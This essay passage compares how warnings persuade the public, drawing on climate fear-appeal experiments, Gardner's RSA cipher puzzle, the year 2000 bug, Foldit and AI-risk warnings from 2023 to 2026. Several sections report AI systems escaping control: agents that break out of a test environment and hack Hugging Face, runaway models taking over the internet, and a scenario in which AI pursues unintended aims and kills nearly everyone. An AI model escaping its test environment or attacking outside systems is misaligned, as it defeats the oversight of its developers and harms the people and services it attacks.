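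Advice aimed at individuals does not always help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), another comparison of many messages, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this approach. Knowing their footprint shows people their share of the problem but gives them little reason to think that reducing it would matter.

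### Several emotions at once

Both sides of this dispute usually assume that a message produces one emotion, which then pushes people towards action or away from it. Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz have argued against analysing emotions one at a time. One reason is that people can feel several emotions at once. *From detached to alarmed* (2025) cites a survey of 10,000 young people in which 67 percent reported fear about climate change and 57 percent reported anger, so at least 24 percent must have reported both. The paper sorts people by their whole mixture of emotions about the environment, and uses those mixtures to predict how concerned they are and what they would sacrifice.

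In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, Spampatti and Doell looked more closely at the 5,167 people who had read the frightening message in the 63-country experiment. They report that the message raised anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt together, and reduced hope and indifference. Stronger negative emotions were associated with better results on every outcome, including tree planting. Weaker results were associated mainly with indifference and, to a lesser extent, with helplessness.

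This is only limited evidence against the idea that helplessness explains why people planted fewer trees. Spampatti and Doell compared people who had all read the same text, and those who already cared about the climate would both feel worse and plant more. The frightening message could still have reduced tree planting on average. Spampatti and Doell advise communicators to reduce indifference. Alarm is one way to do that, but anything else that makes people care would work too. They did not test whether curiosity would.

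### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

Existential risk from AI resembles climate change in ways that matter for persuasion. Both threaten the whole world, both seem distant to many people, and campaigners on either issue have to ask for collective action.

But climate campaigners have better evidence to work with than people who warn about AI. Thermometers have recorded a rise in the world's average temperature over the past 150 years, so people can accept the measurement while arguing about its consequences. Nobody can measure loss of control of AI before it happens. The climate message that most increased belief used disasters that had already struck the reader's region. A speaker on AI could describe real frauds or cyberattacks nearby, but this would change the subject as well as bring the danger closer. A reader who comes to fear a cloned voice on the telephone may want stricter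 fraud laws and still think that extinction is a fantasy.

Scientists also agree about the climate. One of the eleven messages was little more than a pie chart showing that 99 percent of climate scientists think the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Van Bavel and Packer report that it did better than the frightening message on every measure except sharing. Nobody could honestly make a similar chart about losing control of AI, because experts disagree about how likely that is. Climate researchers could also ask people about nine specific policies, most of them familiar. AI campaigners have policies to propose, but it is less clear which would prevent the harm.

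Most people in the 63-country experiment already believed in climate change, and the frightening message reduced support for climate policies among those who didn't. The audience for warnings about extinction from AI may well include more doubters. If they react as the climate doubters did, a frightening message could spread widely online and still reduce support for regulating AI.

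## Three technical problems made public: a cipher, the year 2000 bug and protein folding

People who explain AI risk usually have to start with a technical problem that their audience has never noticed. Others have faced the same task. In August 1977, the columnist Martin Gardner presented a new cipher to readers of *Scientific American* as a puzzle. During the 1990s, the Canadian computer specialist Peter de Jager and many others warned that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. In 2008, researchers in Seattle released a game about folding proteins. These cases can't settle which tone works better, because they differed in subject as much as in tone and had no comparison groups. But they produced unusually concrete results, such as letters, repaired programs and a solved enzyme structure.

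### A cipher for readers to break

*The Mathematical Games of Martin Gardner* (mscroggs, 2016) traces Gardner's column, Mathematical Games, to a December 1956 article about hexaflexagons, folded paper toys with hidden faces, which started a craze in New York. Gardner had no mathematical training beyond high school and considered this a strength. It probably helped him judge what readers could follow.

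Gardner opens *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years* with Edgar Allan Poe's claim that people can break any cipher that people can invent, then tells readers that Poe was wrong. Readers who had confidently agreed with Poe learn that they were mistaken, which tends to make people curious.

Gardner first describes a cipher that is unbreakable even in theory. The sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by a random number of places, chosen with a spinner, and never uses the same list of shifts again. This leaves no pattern for a codebreaker to find. But the receiver needs the list in advance, and it has to be as long as the message. This raises the question of whether people could write to each other in secret without exchanging a key first.

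In 1976 the engineers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that each person publish a procedure for locking messages and keep the unlocking procedure secret. Gardner compares the locking procedure to a trapdoor that is easy to drop through but hard to climb back up without knowing where the secret button is. Diffie and Hellman had not found a fully satisfactory trapdoor, but in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made one from prime numbers. The cipher is called RSA after their initials. Rivest (2026), in *On the growth of cryptography*, recalls that he and Shamir proposed many methods and Adleman broke most of them.

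RSA also works with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator.

1. The receiver picks two primes, say 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22. She publishes 22 and a second number, 3.
2. A stranger wants to send her the letter D, the fourth in the alphabet. He raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 22. He sends her the remainder, 20.
3. The receiver has a secret number, 7. She raises 20 to the power of 7, which gives 1,280,000,000, and divides by 22. The remainder is 4, so the letter was D.

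To find the 7, she subtracted 1 from each of her primes, 2 and 11, and multiplied the results, 1 and 10, to get 10. Then she looked for a number that she could multiply by 3 to get one more than a multiple of 10. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. An eavesdropper could do the same once he had split 22 into 2 and 11, which takes a second. In 1977, nobody knew a practical way to split the product of two primes that each had more than 60 digits.

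The receiver can also sign a message with the same numbers. If the receiver raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 22, the remainder is 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power of 3, divide by 22, and get a remainder of 4, the original message. With large primes, only someone who knew the secret number could have produced the signature.

The cipher depends on multiplying two large primes being far easier than factoring their product. Gardner reports that a computer needed at most about seven minutes to test whether a 130-digit number was prime. Rivest estimated that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years.

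The MIT group also encoded an English sentence using a 129-digit product of two primes, and Gardner printed the result with an offer of $100 to the first person to decode it. He left out some technical details, but told readers they could fill this information gap with the group's memo, which Rivest would send to anyone who mailed him an envelope with 35 cents in postage.

Thousands of them wrote in. Rivest's *The Early Days of RSA* puts the number of copies mailed at 4,000. *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023), a blog post, says that requests rose to 7,000. It also reports that the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, pressed the three inventors not to publish, and that the copies did not go out until December. Each request took an envelope, a stamp and some patience, so it shows much stronger interest than a click on a headline.

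### The prize, 17 years later

Nobody won the $100 until 1994, when Atkins, Graff and colleagues did so by the method they describe in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. In August 1993 they asked for volunteers on the internet, and about 600 people lent them time on more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends. One company ran the program on a couple of fax machines. On 2 April 1994, after about seven months of collecting data and 45 hours of calculation on a very large computer, they found the two primes. The decoded message became the title of their paper, and they gave the prize to the Free Software Foundation.

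Rivest's estimate had been far too high. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years, but he no longer remembers how he got the figure. Most of the error arose because faster factoring methods had not been invented in 1977. Atkins and colleagues think a newer method would have had a fair chance of finding the primes in two months on the very fast computer that Rivest had imagined.

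The mistake seems to have done the inventors little harm. Readers expect someone to solve a puzzle eventually, and Gardner had told them the group had no proof that the cipher was secure. Rivest calls his estimate "infamous" and the prize the "cheapest purchase of computing time ever".

The puzzle also led Atkins and colleagues to warn that any organization with a few million dollars and a few months to spare could break RSA with numbers of about 155 digits, which many people used. Rivest says the solution helped establish what size of number is secure. The volunteers who helped solve the puzzle produced evidence about a real risk without anyone having to frighten them into helping.

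### Doomsday 2000

The year 2000 bug began when programmers saved memory by writing years with two digits, such as 69 for 1969. Computer memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. The shortcut worked until the year became 00. In 1999, a program that calculated the age of a woman born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. It might then crash, refuse her a loan, or print nonsense that a clerk would correct by hand.

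People could agree that the fault existed and still disagree about how much harm it would do. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a British consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 percent could give "non-compliant results". Some of those packages would not run after 1999, while others made only occasional mistakes.

De Jager noticed the fault in 1977 while starting up a banking system at IBM. The machine prompted him for the date, and he told his manager that it would not work in 2000. *Time* reports that the manager laughed. *The Y2K Computer Bug* (Best, 1999) recounts that de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993. He compared computer professionals to a driver who sees he is about to crash. He predicted that the fault would cost billions of dollars in programming, and blamed his colleagues for being reluctant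 to deal with it.

De Jager (1997) later asked readers, in *You've got to be Kidding!*, to imagine a day without air traffic, traffic lights or deliveries. The description begins with the words "Unless they are fixed", so it has the conditional form of a classic fear appeal. The problem also had a believable remedy, which was to find the faulty dates and rewrite the code, or replace the equipment. Even the economist John Quiggin, who thinks most of the spending was wasted, accepts in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that programmers could have fixed the fault completely, except in chips built into other equipment.

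Politicians were late to take notice of the year 2000 bug. President Clinton set up a council on it in February 1998, and Britain spent £70 million on a training programme for small and medium-sized businesses. Quiggin cites cost estimates as high as US$500 billion worldwide and A$12 billion for Australia, though he suspects the Australian figure is too high.

Public fear was probably not the main reason organizations paid for repairs. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued against repairs would get little credit if nothing went wrong and could end up in court if something did, while one who repaired everything ran almost no risk of blame. But public alarm may have helped get the repairs funded. When Quiggin wrote about the bug again 25 years after the event, a software engineer replied that the panic had probably been politically necessary.

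### What the public feared

Gallup (1999) polled Americans five times in the last 13 months before the date change.

| Percentage of Americans who | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard a great deal about the bug | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| expected it to cause major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| thought banking or accounting systems likely to fail | 63 | 55 | 48 | 38 | 34 |
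| had stockpiled food and water or planned to | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |

People heard much more about the bug and feared it much less. News of the repairs is a plausible reason for the lower fear. In August 1999, Gallup found widespread confidence in the preparations of big companies and every level of government. By autumn, nine out of ten bank customers thought the banks were ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey Finds Growing Confidence About Y2K*.

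In Hawaii, this reassurance seems to have worked one industry at a time. Banks there had spent millions of dollars on upgrades and told their customers about them. In a poll reported by the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999), the share of people very worried about banks fell from 27 to 13 percent between February and December 1999. The share at least somewhat worried about medical and emergency services fell only from 56 to 52 percent.

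The national polls don't show such a contrast, though. Over the year, the share of Americans who expected air traffic control or hospital equipment to fail fell by about two fifths, nearly as much as for banks. People may also have relaxed because two dates on which forecasters had predicted trouble, 1 January and 9 September 1999, had passed quietly. The polls can't separate these causes.

Stockpiling plans rose while fear fell. Storing water is cheap, and a household needs to do it only once, so people may have considered it without being very afraid. Fewer people seem to have stockpiled than had planned to. CBS News' *Poll* reported that, after the date change, only about a quarter of respondents said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61 percent said they had made no preparations.

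### Prevented, or never serious?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In a CBS News poll, 1 percent of Americans said the bug had caused them any problem. Asked why there had been so few problems, 63 percent credited the repairs and 32 percent said the problem had never been serious. When YouGov later asked Americans aged 30 and over, 57 percent said people had expressed too much concern. The polls asked different questions, and someone could believe both that the repairs had worked and that the concern had been excessive.

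Rankin (2000) claimed in *Rankin On Thursday*, a column of 6 January 2000, that the benefits had exceeded the costs, while others were already calling the whole scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. A quiet day in a country that had made extensive repairs is consistent with either view, so the best evidence comes from places that had made few repairs.

Italy was the best-known of the countries that had done little to prepare for the year 2000 bug. Its official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. The British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. A few days before the date change, Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans expected major problems in other countries. But Italy had no serious failures. According to Quiggin, small businesses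 and schools that had done nothing also had few problems.

In its final report defending the repairs, Clinton's council suggested that countries that had done little were less technically advanced and so less vulnerable. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. Others argued that such countries had borrowed American solutions. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have saved money by borrowing them too.

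The council also said that small firms tend not to report faults that they fix quickly. More than 70 percent of companies had already had some failure before the date change, and the public had heard of almost none of these failures. Quiggin takes this as support for his recommendation, "fix on failure", which means repairing most programs only after they fail.

Quiggin makes a good case that many organizations spent too much. In his later essay, *Y2K*, he recalls sitting on the board of a government body whose official instructions included checking the microwave ovens. But the countries that spent little are an imperfect comparison. Italy did repair some critical systems, and its companies may have received repaired software from foreign suppliers without paying for the work. Italy's experience therefore suggests that a smaller effort would have been enough, but it can't show what would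 have happened with no repairs anywhere.

Quiggin's other main argument has a similar weakness. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But programmers had already repaired many of the systems that ran smoothly in 1999, so that year is a poor guide to what unrepaired systems would have done.

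The engineers who replied to Quiggin's essay described what the repairs may have prevented. One had found faults in software for laboratories that test samples from millions of patients in Queensland. He explained that samples spoil, so even a short failure creates an urgent backlog. Another had found no serious faults himself but suspected that, without the repairs, Australian welfare payments would have stopped for hours or days. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, so the dispute is mostly about how many systems were critical. Nobody has carried out the evaluation that could settle it. Australia's 17-page official account of its programme contained no cost-benefit analysis.

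Neither side is neutral, since the engineers had done the repairs and Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. But he published his prediction when events could still have proved him wrong, while someone who says after a quiet New Year that the repairs prevented a disaster doesn't take that risk.

If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they never see the evidence that would have proved the warning right. Critics can then call it a false alarm, which is how Quiggin thinks most people remember the bug. People who give a warning can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what will fail, by when, and in which unprepared places. This is difficult for loss of control of AI, because the date is unknown. There may also be no equivalent of Italy, since an AI system that escaped control in one country could do harm in all of them.

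### Foldit

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the chain was one of biology's hardest problems. In 2008, biochemists and computer scientists at the University of Washington released Foldit, a free online game in which players fold a protein. They can drag parts of the chain, hold them in place with virtual rubber bands, and have the computer adjust the rest to fit better. Natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes, so the score goes up as the calculated energy goes down. Players compete for points but can also form teams and share their methods.

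More than 57,000 people had played the protein-folding game by the time Cooper, Khatib and colleagues published *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (2010). On most of the test puzzles, the best players matched or beat the laboratory's prediction program. They did especially well when they had to make a shape worse before they could improve it.

In 2011, Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues reported in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* that Foldit players had helped find the shape of a protein, an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Scientists had X-ray measurements of the enzyme but had failed for more than a decade to work out its shape. They gave the problem to the players for three weeks, and one team's model was accurate enough for the scientists to work out the rest using the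 X-ray data.

DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold later took over most of this work. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurement, and DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Foldit's players had already begun designing proteins that don't exist in nature. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick et al., 2019) reports that 56 of the 146 player designs made in the laboratory folded into stable shapes.

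Foldit's score, like the one in the boat race, was imperfect, because the calculated energy only approximates the real energy. But the scientists checked the players' best models against measurements before accepting them, so a high score alone did not count as success.

### Repairs, recruits and people who like puzzles

The warnings about the year 2000 bug helped bring about an enormous amount of work, including repairs to computers around the world and a new presidential council. The bug suited a warning well because it had a known remedy and a deadline that everyone knew. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury noted firms could plan for the bug because, unlike most economic shocks, it had a precise date. The Treasury also thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, rather than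 the bug itself.

Neither the cipher nor the protein problems had a known solution or a deadline that mattered. The cipher's $100 prize was supposed to expire on 1 April 1982, but Gardner's column did not mention this and everyone involved forgot. These problems needed people willing to try things, most of which would fail. Frightening the public about proteins would not have taught anyone how to fold one. A puzzle about two-digit dates could have taught people how the year 2000 bug worked, but it probably would not have persuaded a bank to rewrite its accounting software.

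The AI alignment problem, like protein folding in 2008, needs people who will try things. It may also require companies and governments to spend money on precautions before anything goes wrong, as the year 2000 bug did. But campaigners can't give them a deadline or a repair that is certain to work.

Puzzles probably attract mainly people who already like puzzles. Gardner's readers were already reading a science magazine column called Mathematical Games. The organizers of the 1993 effort advertised on mailing lists for number theorists and cypherpunks (activists who promote encryption), and on online forums about security and mathematics. Their list of contributors includes a Len Adleman, presumably one of the inventors of RSA. Foldit reached further, since many of its players had no training in biochemistry, but they still chose to spend their evenings on a difficult puzzle. By contrast,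 96 percent of Americans had heard at least something about the year 2000 bug by the time it was due. Tone isn't the only reason for the difference, since nearly everyone had a bank account to worry about, while few people had any need to break a cipher.

A narrow audience can be enough for recruitment. The ten largest contributors to the 1994 cipher solution supplied about 41 percent of the volunteers' data, according to the list Atkins and colleagues published, and a single Foldit team produced the model used to solve the structure of the monkey virus enzyme.

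## Public warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

People who warn the public about AI mostly want governments and companies to slow down, so they need a far larger audience than Gardner or the designers of Foldit did. Since 2023 they have tried open letters, a scenario, a book, a film and a resignation post. Nearly all of these warn that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Their requests vary more, and most require very little of an ordinary reader.

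### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. One question in the letter, quoted by Techdirt, was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

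Anyone could sign in a minute, so self-efficacy was high. Response efficacy was much lower, because only a handful of companies could carry out the pause, and none did.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) names some of its hundreds of signatories, including Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement warns of the most severe possible outcome but doesn't specify how AI would kill people, when, or how likely this is, and it doesn't call on anyone in particular to act. In the fear experiments, messages of this kind had some of the smallest effects.

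The signatures may have mattered more than the sentence. A reader who learned that the heads of three leading AI companies feared their own technology had a reason to take the warning seriously, or to question their motives.

### A scenario, a book and a film

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, supplied the mechanism and the date that the extinction statement lacked. In its month-by-month story, a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems pursue aims their makers never intended. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control. A reader who finds the steps believable may come to see the danger as close, which raises susceptibility. But *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast and gives the public no task, and executives and officials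 make the decisions in the story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put their message in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the fear appeals in health leaflets, the title is a conditional warning, but it warns readers about what will happen if somebody else acts rather than if they fail to act themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and encourage citizens to press their politicians for one. This advice is easy to follow, but to expect it to work, readers have to believe that the politicians will listen, that rival governments will sign, and that the ban will hold.

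The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) covers both AI's possibilities and its potential disasters, but its trailer focuses mostly on the disasters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a speaker who knows people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". That line makes the danger feel near and personal but gives parents nothing they can do about it.

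### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

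Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon's post named no dangerous project, no negligent decision and no law that would help. Coxon mainly addressed other laboratory researchers and urged them to consider calling for different conditions. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts for a local news outlet read the post and asked her what to do, and Forlini found no answer in it. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* quotes Coxon giving an answer on Fox News, where he said that countries have no choice except to cooperate, but people who saw only the post got a frightening warning with no remedy.

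Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of the most powerful AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that he feared a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be much less severe than extinction, but it would happen much sooner. Parra-Orlandoni notes in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (2026) that Anthropic announced within a week that it would have outside evaluators work inside the company. She thinks AI companies tend to warn in the language of danger, which can justify emergency measures, and then respond in the language of risk, with audits and reports. Bringing in evaluators was a definite remedy, but it was for Anthropic to carry out and gave everyone else nothing to do.

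By then, lay readers could do more than in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, so readers could write to their representatives about an actual proposal, and people on social media were telling each other to call their legislators. The best-known warnings rarely included this advice, although it would have taken only one sentence.

Some campaigners pair the threat with a remedy and use headlines that arouse curiosity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British non-profit, has paid popular video makers to promote its message in videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". That title combines a threat, the promise of an easy remedy and an information gap. ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

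### Why one post spread

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, by Forlini's count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had been far more senior than Coxon, drew 6.1 million views with a "nearly identical" post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, got about a million.

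The messages were so alike that their wording can't explain much of the difference, and Lichtenberg points to the audience instead. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and that summer OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Forlini thinks the hack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. The warnings of 2023 had lacked such an example, and the hack is closer to what Hiroshima did for the atomic scientists.

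Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so more of them repeat it. A true claim can start one as easily as a false claim. If this is what happened, other campaigners can learn little about how to write from the size of Coxon's audience.

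### What the polls show

Answers to polls about AI depend heavily on the wording, so asking the same question repeatedly is the best way to track a trend. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* covers a milder question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI would do more good or more harm in their own daily lives. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, a measure of salience, and whether they wanted more regulation of AI.

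| Americans who | Results |
|---|---|
| were concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023 |
| were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 52% in June 2026 |
| expected more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
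| put AI among the top five issues (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September, 21% in October |
| wanted more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025, 66% in October 2026 |

The first wave of warnings barely changed Americans' fear of extinction from AI. YouGov polled before and after the extinction statement, and concern was three points lower in the second poll, which is barely more than sampling error. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 percent on nearly the same question in late 2024. Many people were already worried before anyone published a letter. In a Monmouth University poll of January 2023, listed by AI Impacts, 55 percent were worried about an existential threat from AI, and the same share wanted a federal agency to regulate it as the government regulates drugs.

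In Britain, by contrast, YouGov found after six years of polling that the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly by ten points in 2023. Respondents choose among threats, so their answers may reflect what is in the news more readily than answers to a question about how worried they are.

By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans took the danger seriously, at least when pollsters raised it. In mid-September, 63 percent told Politico's pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 48 percent favoured pausing the development of advanced AI, against 31 percent who wanted it to continue. Later that month, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.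 The words "could" and "potentially" make agreement easy, so comparing the 73 percent with the 46 percent from 2023 does not establish a trend.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read the same warnings. The figures don't explain the difference, but perhaps liberals heard the warnings more often, or perhaps distrust of a president who favours rapid AI development made them readier to believe them.

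Salience changed fastest. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues tripled between December and October, with most of the rise after August. It was still far below the 61 percent who chose inflation and the cost of living. Other opinions hardly moved in September. The share who expected more harm than good was slightly lower at the end of the month than in March. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in a late September AP-NORC poll. YouGov had found 71 percent in May, before the summer's incidents. The two pollsters offered slightly different answer options, so the lower figure doesn't show a fall, but it gives no sign of a jump either. As with *The Day After*, people seem to have thought more about the subject without changing their views much.

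### What else could have moved opinion

Concern about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. The two letters and GPT-4 came out in that period, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The poll measured only the total change, so it can't show how much each of these contributed.

Later changes in opinion have just as many possible causes, including growing use of AI. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent. Using AI could make people more worried or less. In 2023 YouGov found that frequent users were more worried about AI ending humanity than people who never used it (63 percent against 37). In October 2026 Navigator Research found that frequent users were more hopeful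 than anxious about AI in general, while people who rarely or never used it were overwhelmingly anxious.

People may also be worried about jobs or electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026 described by Konduparty, 53 percent feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a poll in which more people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern than named job loss. Navigator's question about priorities covers AI as a whole, so its results don't distinguish people who are angry about their electricity bills from people who fear extinction.

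Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 percentage points in the year to March 2026. The most famous warnings clearly had little to do with this rise. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post came months later. The book appeared during that year, but few people read any given book, and products, jobs and data centres affected far more of them.

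The incidents also helped cause the warnings, so better timing would not be enough to separate their effects in September 2026. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. A person who became worried in September may have been reacting to the attack, to people who warned about it, or to both. Pollsters could ask who had heard of Coxon, but people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with. Only an experiment that shows the warning to randomly chosen people can isolate its effect.

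### Four objections

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings advertise the product. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares at enormous valuations, and warnings that AI could end civilization make it seem powerful enough to justify those valuations and to handle office tasks such as answering emails. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, suspects a different motive. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes his claim that Anthropic uses "fear-mongering" to win regulations, which would presumably burden its smaller rivals more.

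Some of the people who warn have given up money to do it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Serazio, who doesn't claim that the danger is invented, thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. This seems right, and it also means that the objection has no bearing on how large the danger is.

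The marketing theory is hard to test because its supporters can explain almost anything a company does. They can call it selling when Anthropic races ahead, and The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that if the company asks for a slowdown, it may want time to raise profits before it sells its shares. If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are failing, since 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors may feel differently. For campaigners, the polling suggests that independent experts should deliver the warnings. When Navigator Research asked whom people most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies.

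Other critics accept that the speakers are sincere but say they are warning about the wrong thing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and weapons. The Nation gives the example of the Israeli army using an AI tool to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, where the tool did what its users wanted. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said the long-term concerns in the 2023 letter were valid, but that people kept using them to divert attention from present harms.

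This objection combines a judgment about which harms matter most with a factual claim that attention to one harm takes attention from the others. Experimenters have tested the factual claim directly, and polls offer little support for it. After three weeks of headlines about extinction, 52 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. The Contrarian, though hostile to the warnings, concedes that they got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Still, polls of the public can't rule out distraction in legislatures, where time is limited and a law written to prevent extinction may do nothing for someone refused a loan by a faulty system.

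Jordyn Abrams worries that apocalyptic warnings about AI could encourage violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told reporters that AI would probably lead to human extinction, and he had a list of AI leaders to kill. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more extreme acts, and that violent movements from Islamic State to white supremacists have used apocalyptic stories to make such acts seem acceptable. She wants AI leaders to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism".

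Very few people who are frightened of AI become violent. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That would be tens of millions of American adults, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Their rarity is only partly reassuring, because one attacker can kill someone, but it suggests that the belief alone explains little about who attacks.

Abrams's remedy also has a limit. The suspect gave reporters a plain prediction, and a sober speaker who thinks extinction is likely would have to say much the same thing. A calmer tone may still remove the villains and the countdown, which is worth doing. A speaker can also say that violence is wrong and would wreck the cooperation that any slowdown needs. The research on efficacy suggests that warnings should also give people a lawful action to take, though nobody has tested whether this prevents violence. Someone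 who believes that disaster is coming and that lawful action is useless seems more dangerous than someone with a bill to support, so a warning that offers no such action may make violence more likely as well as frighten people to no purpose.

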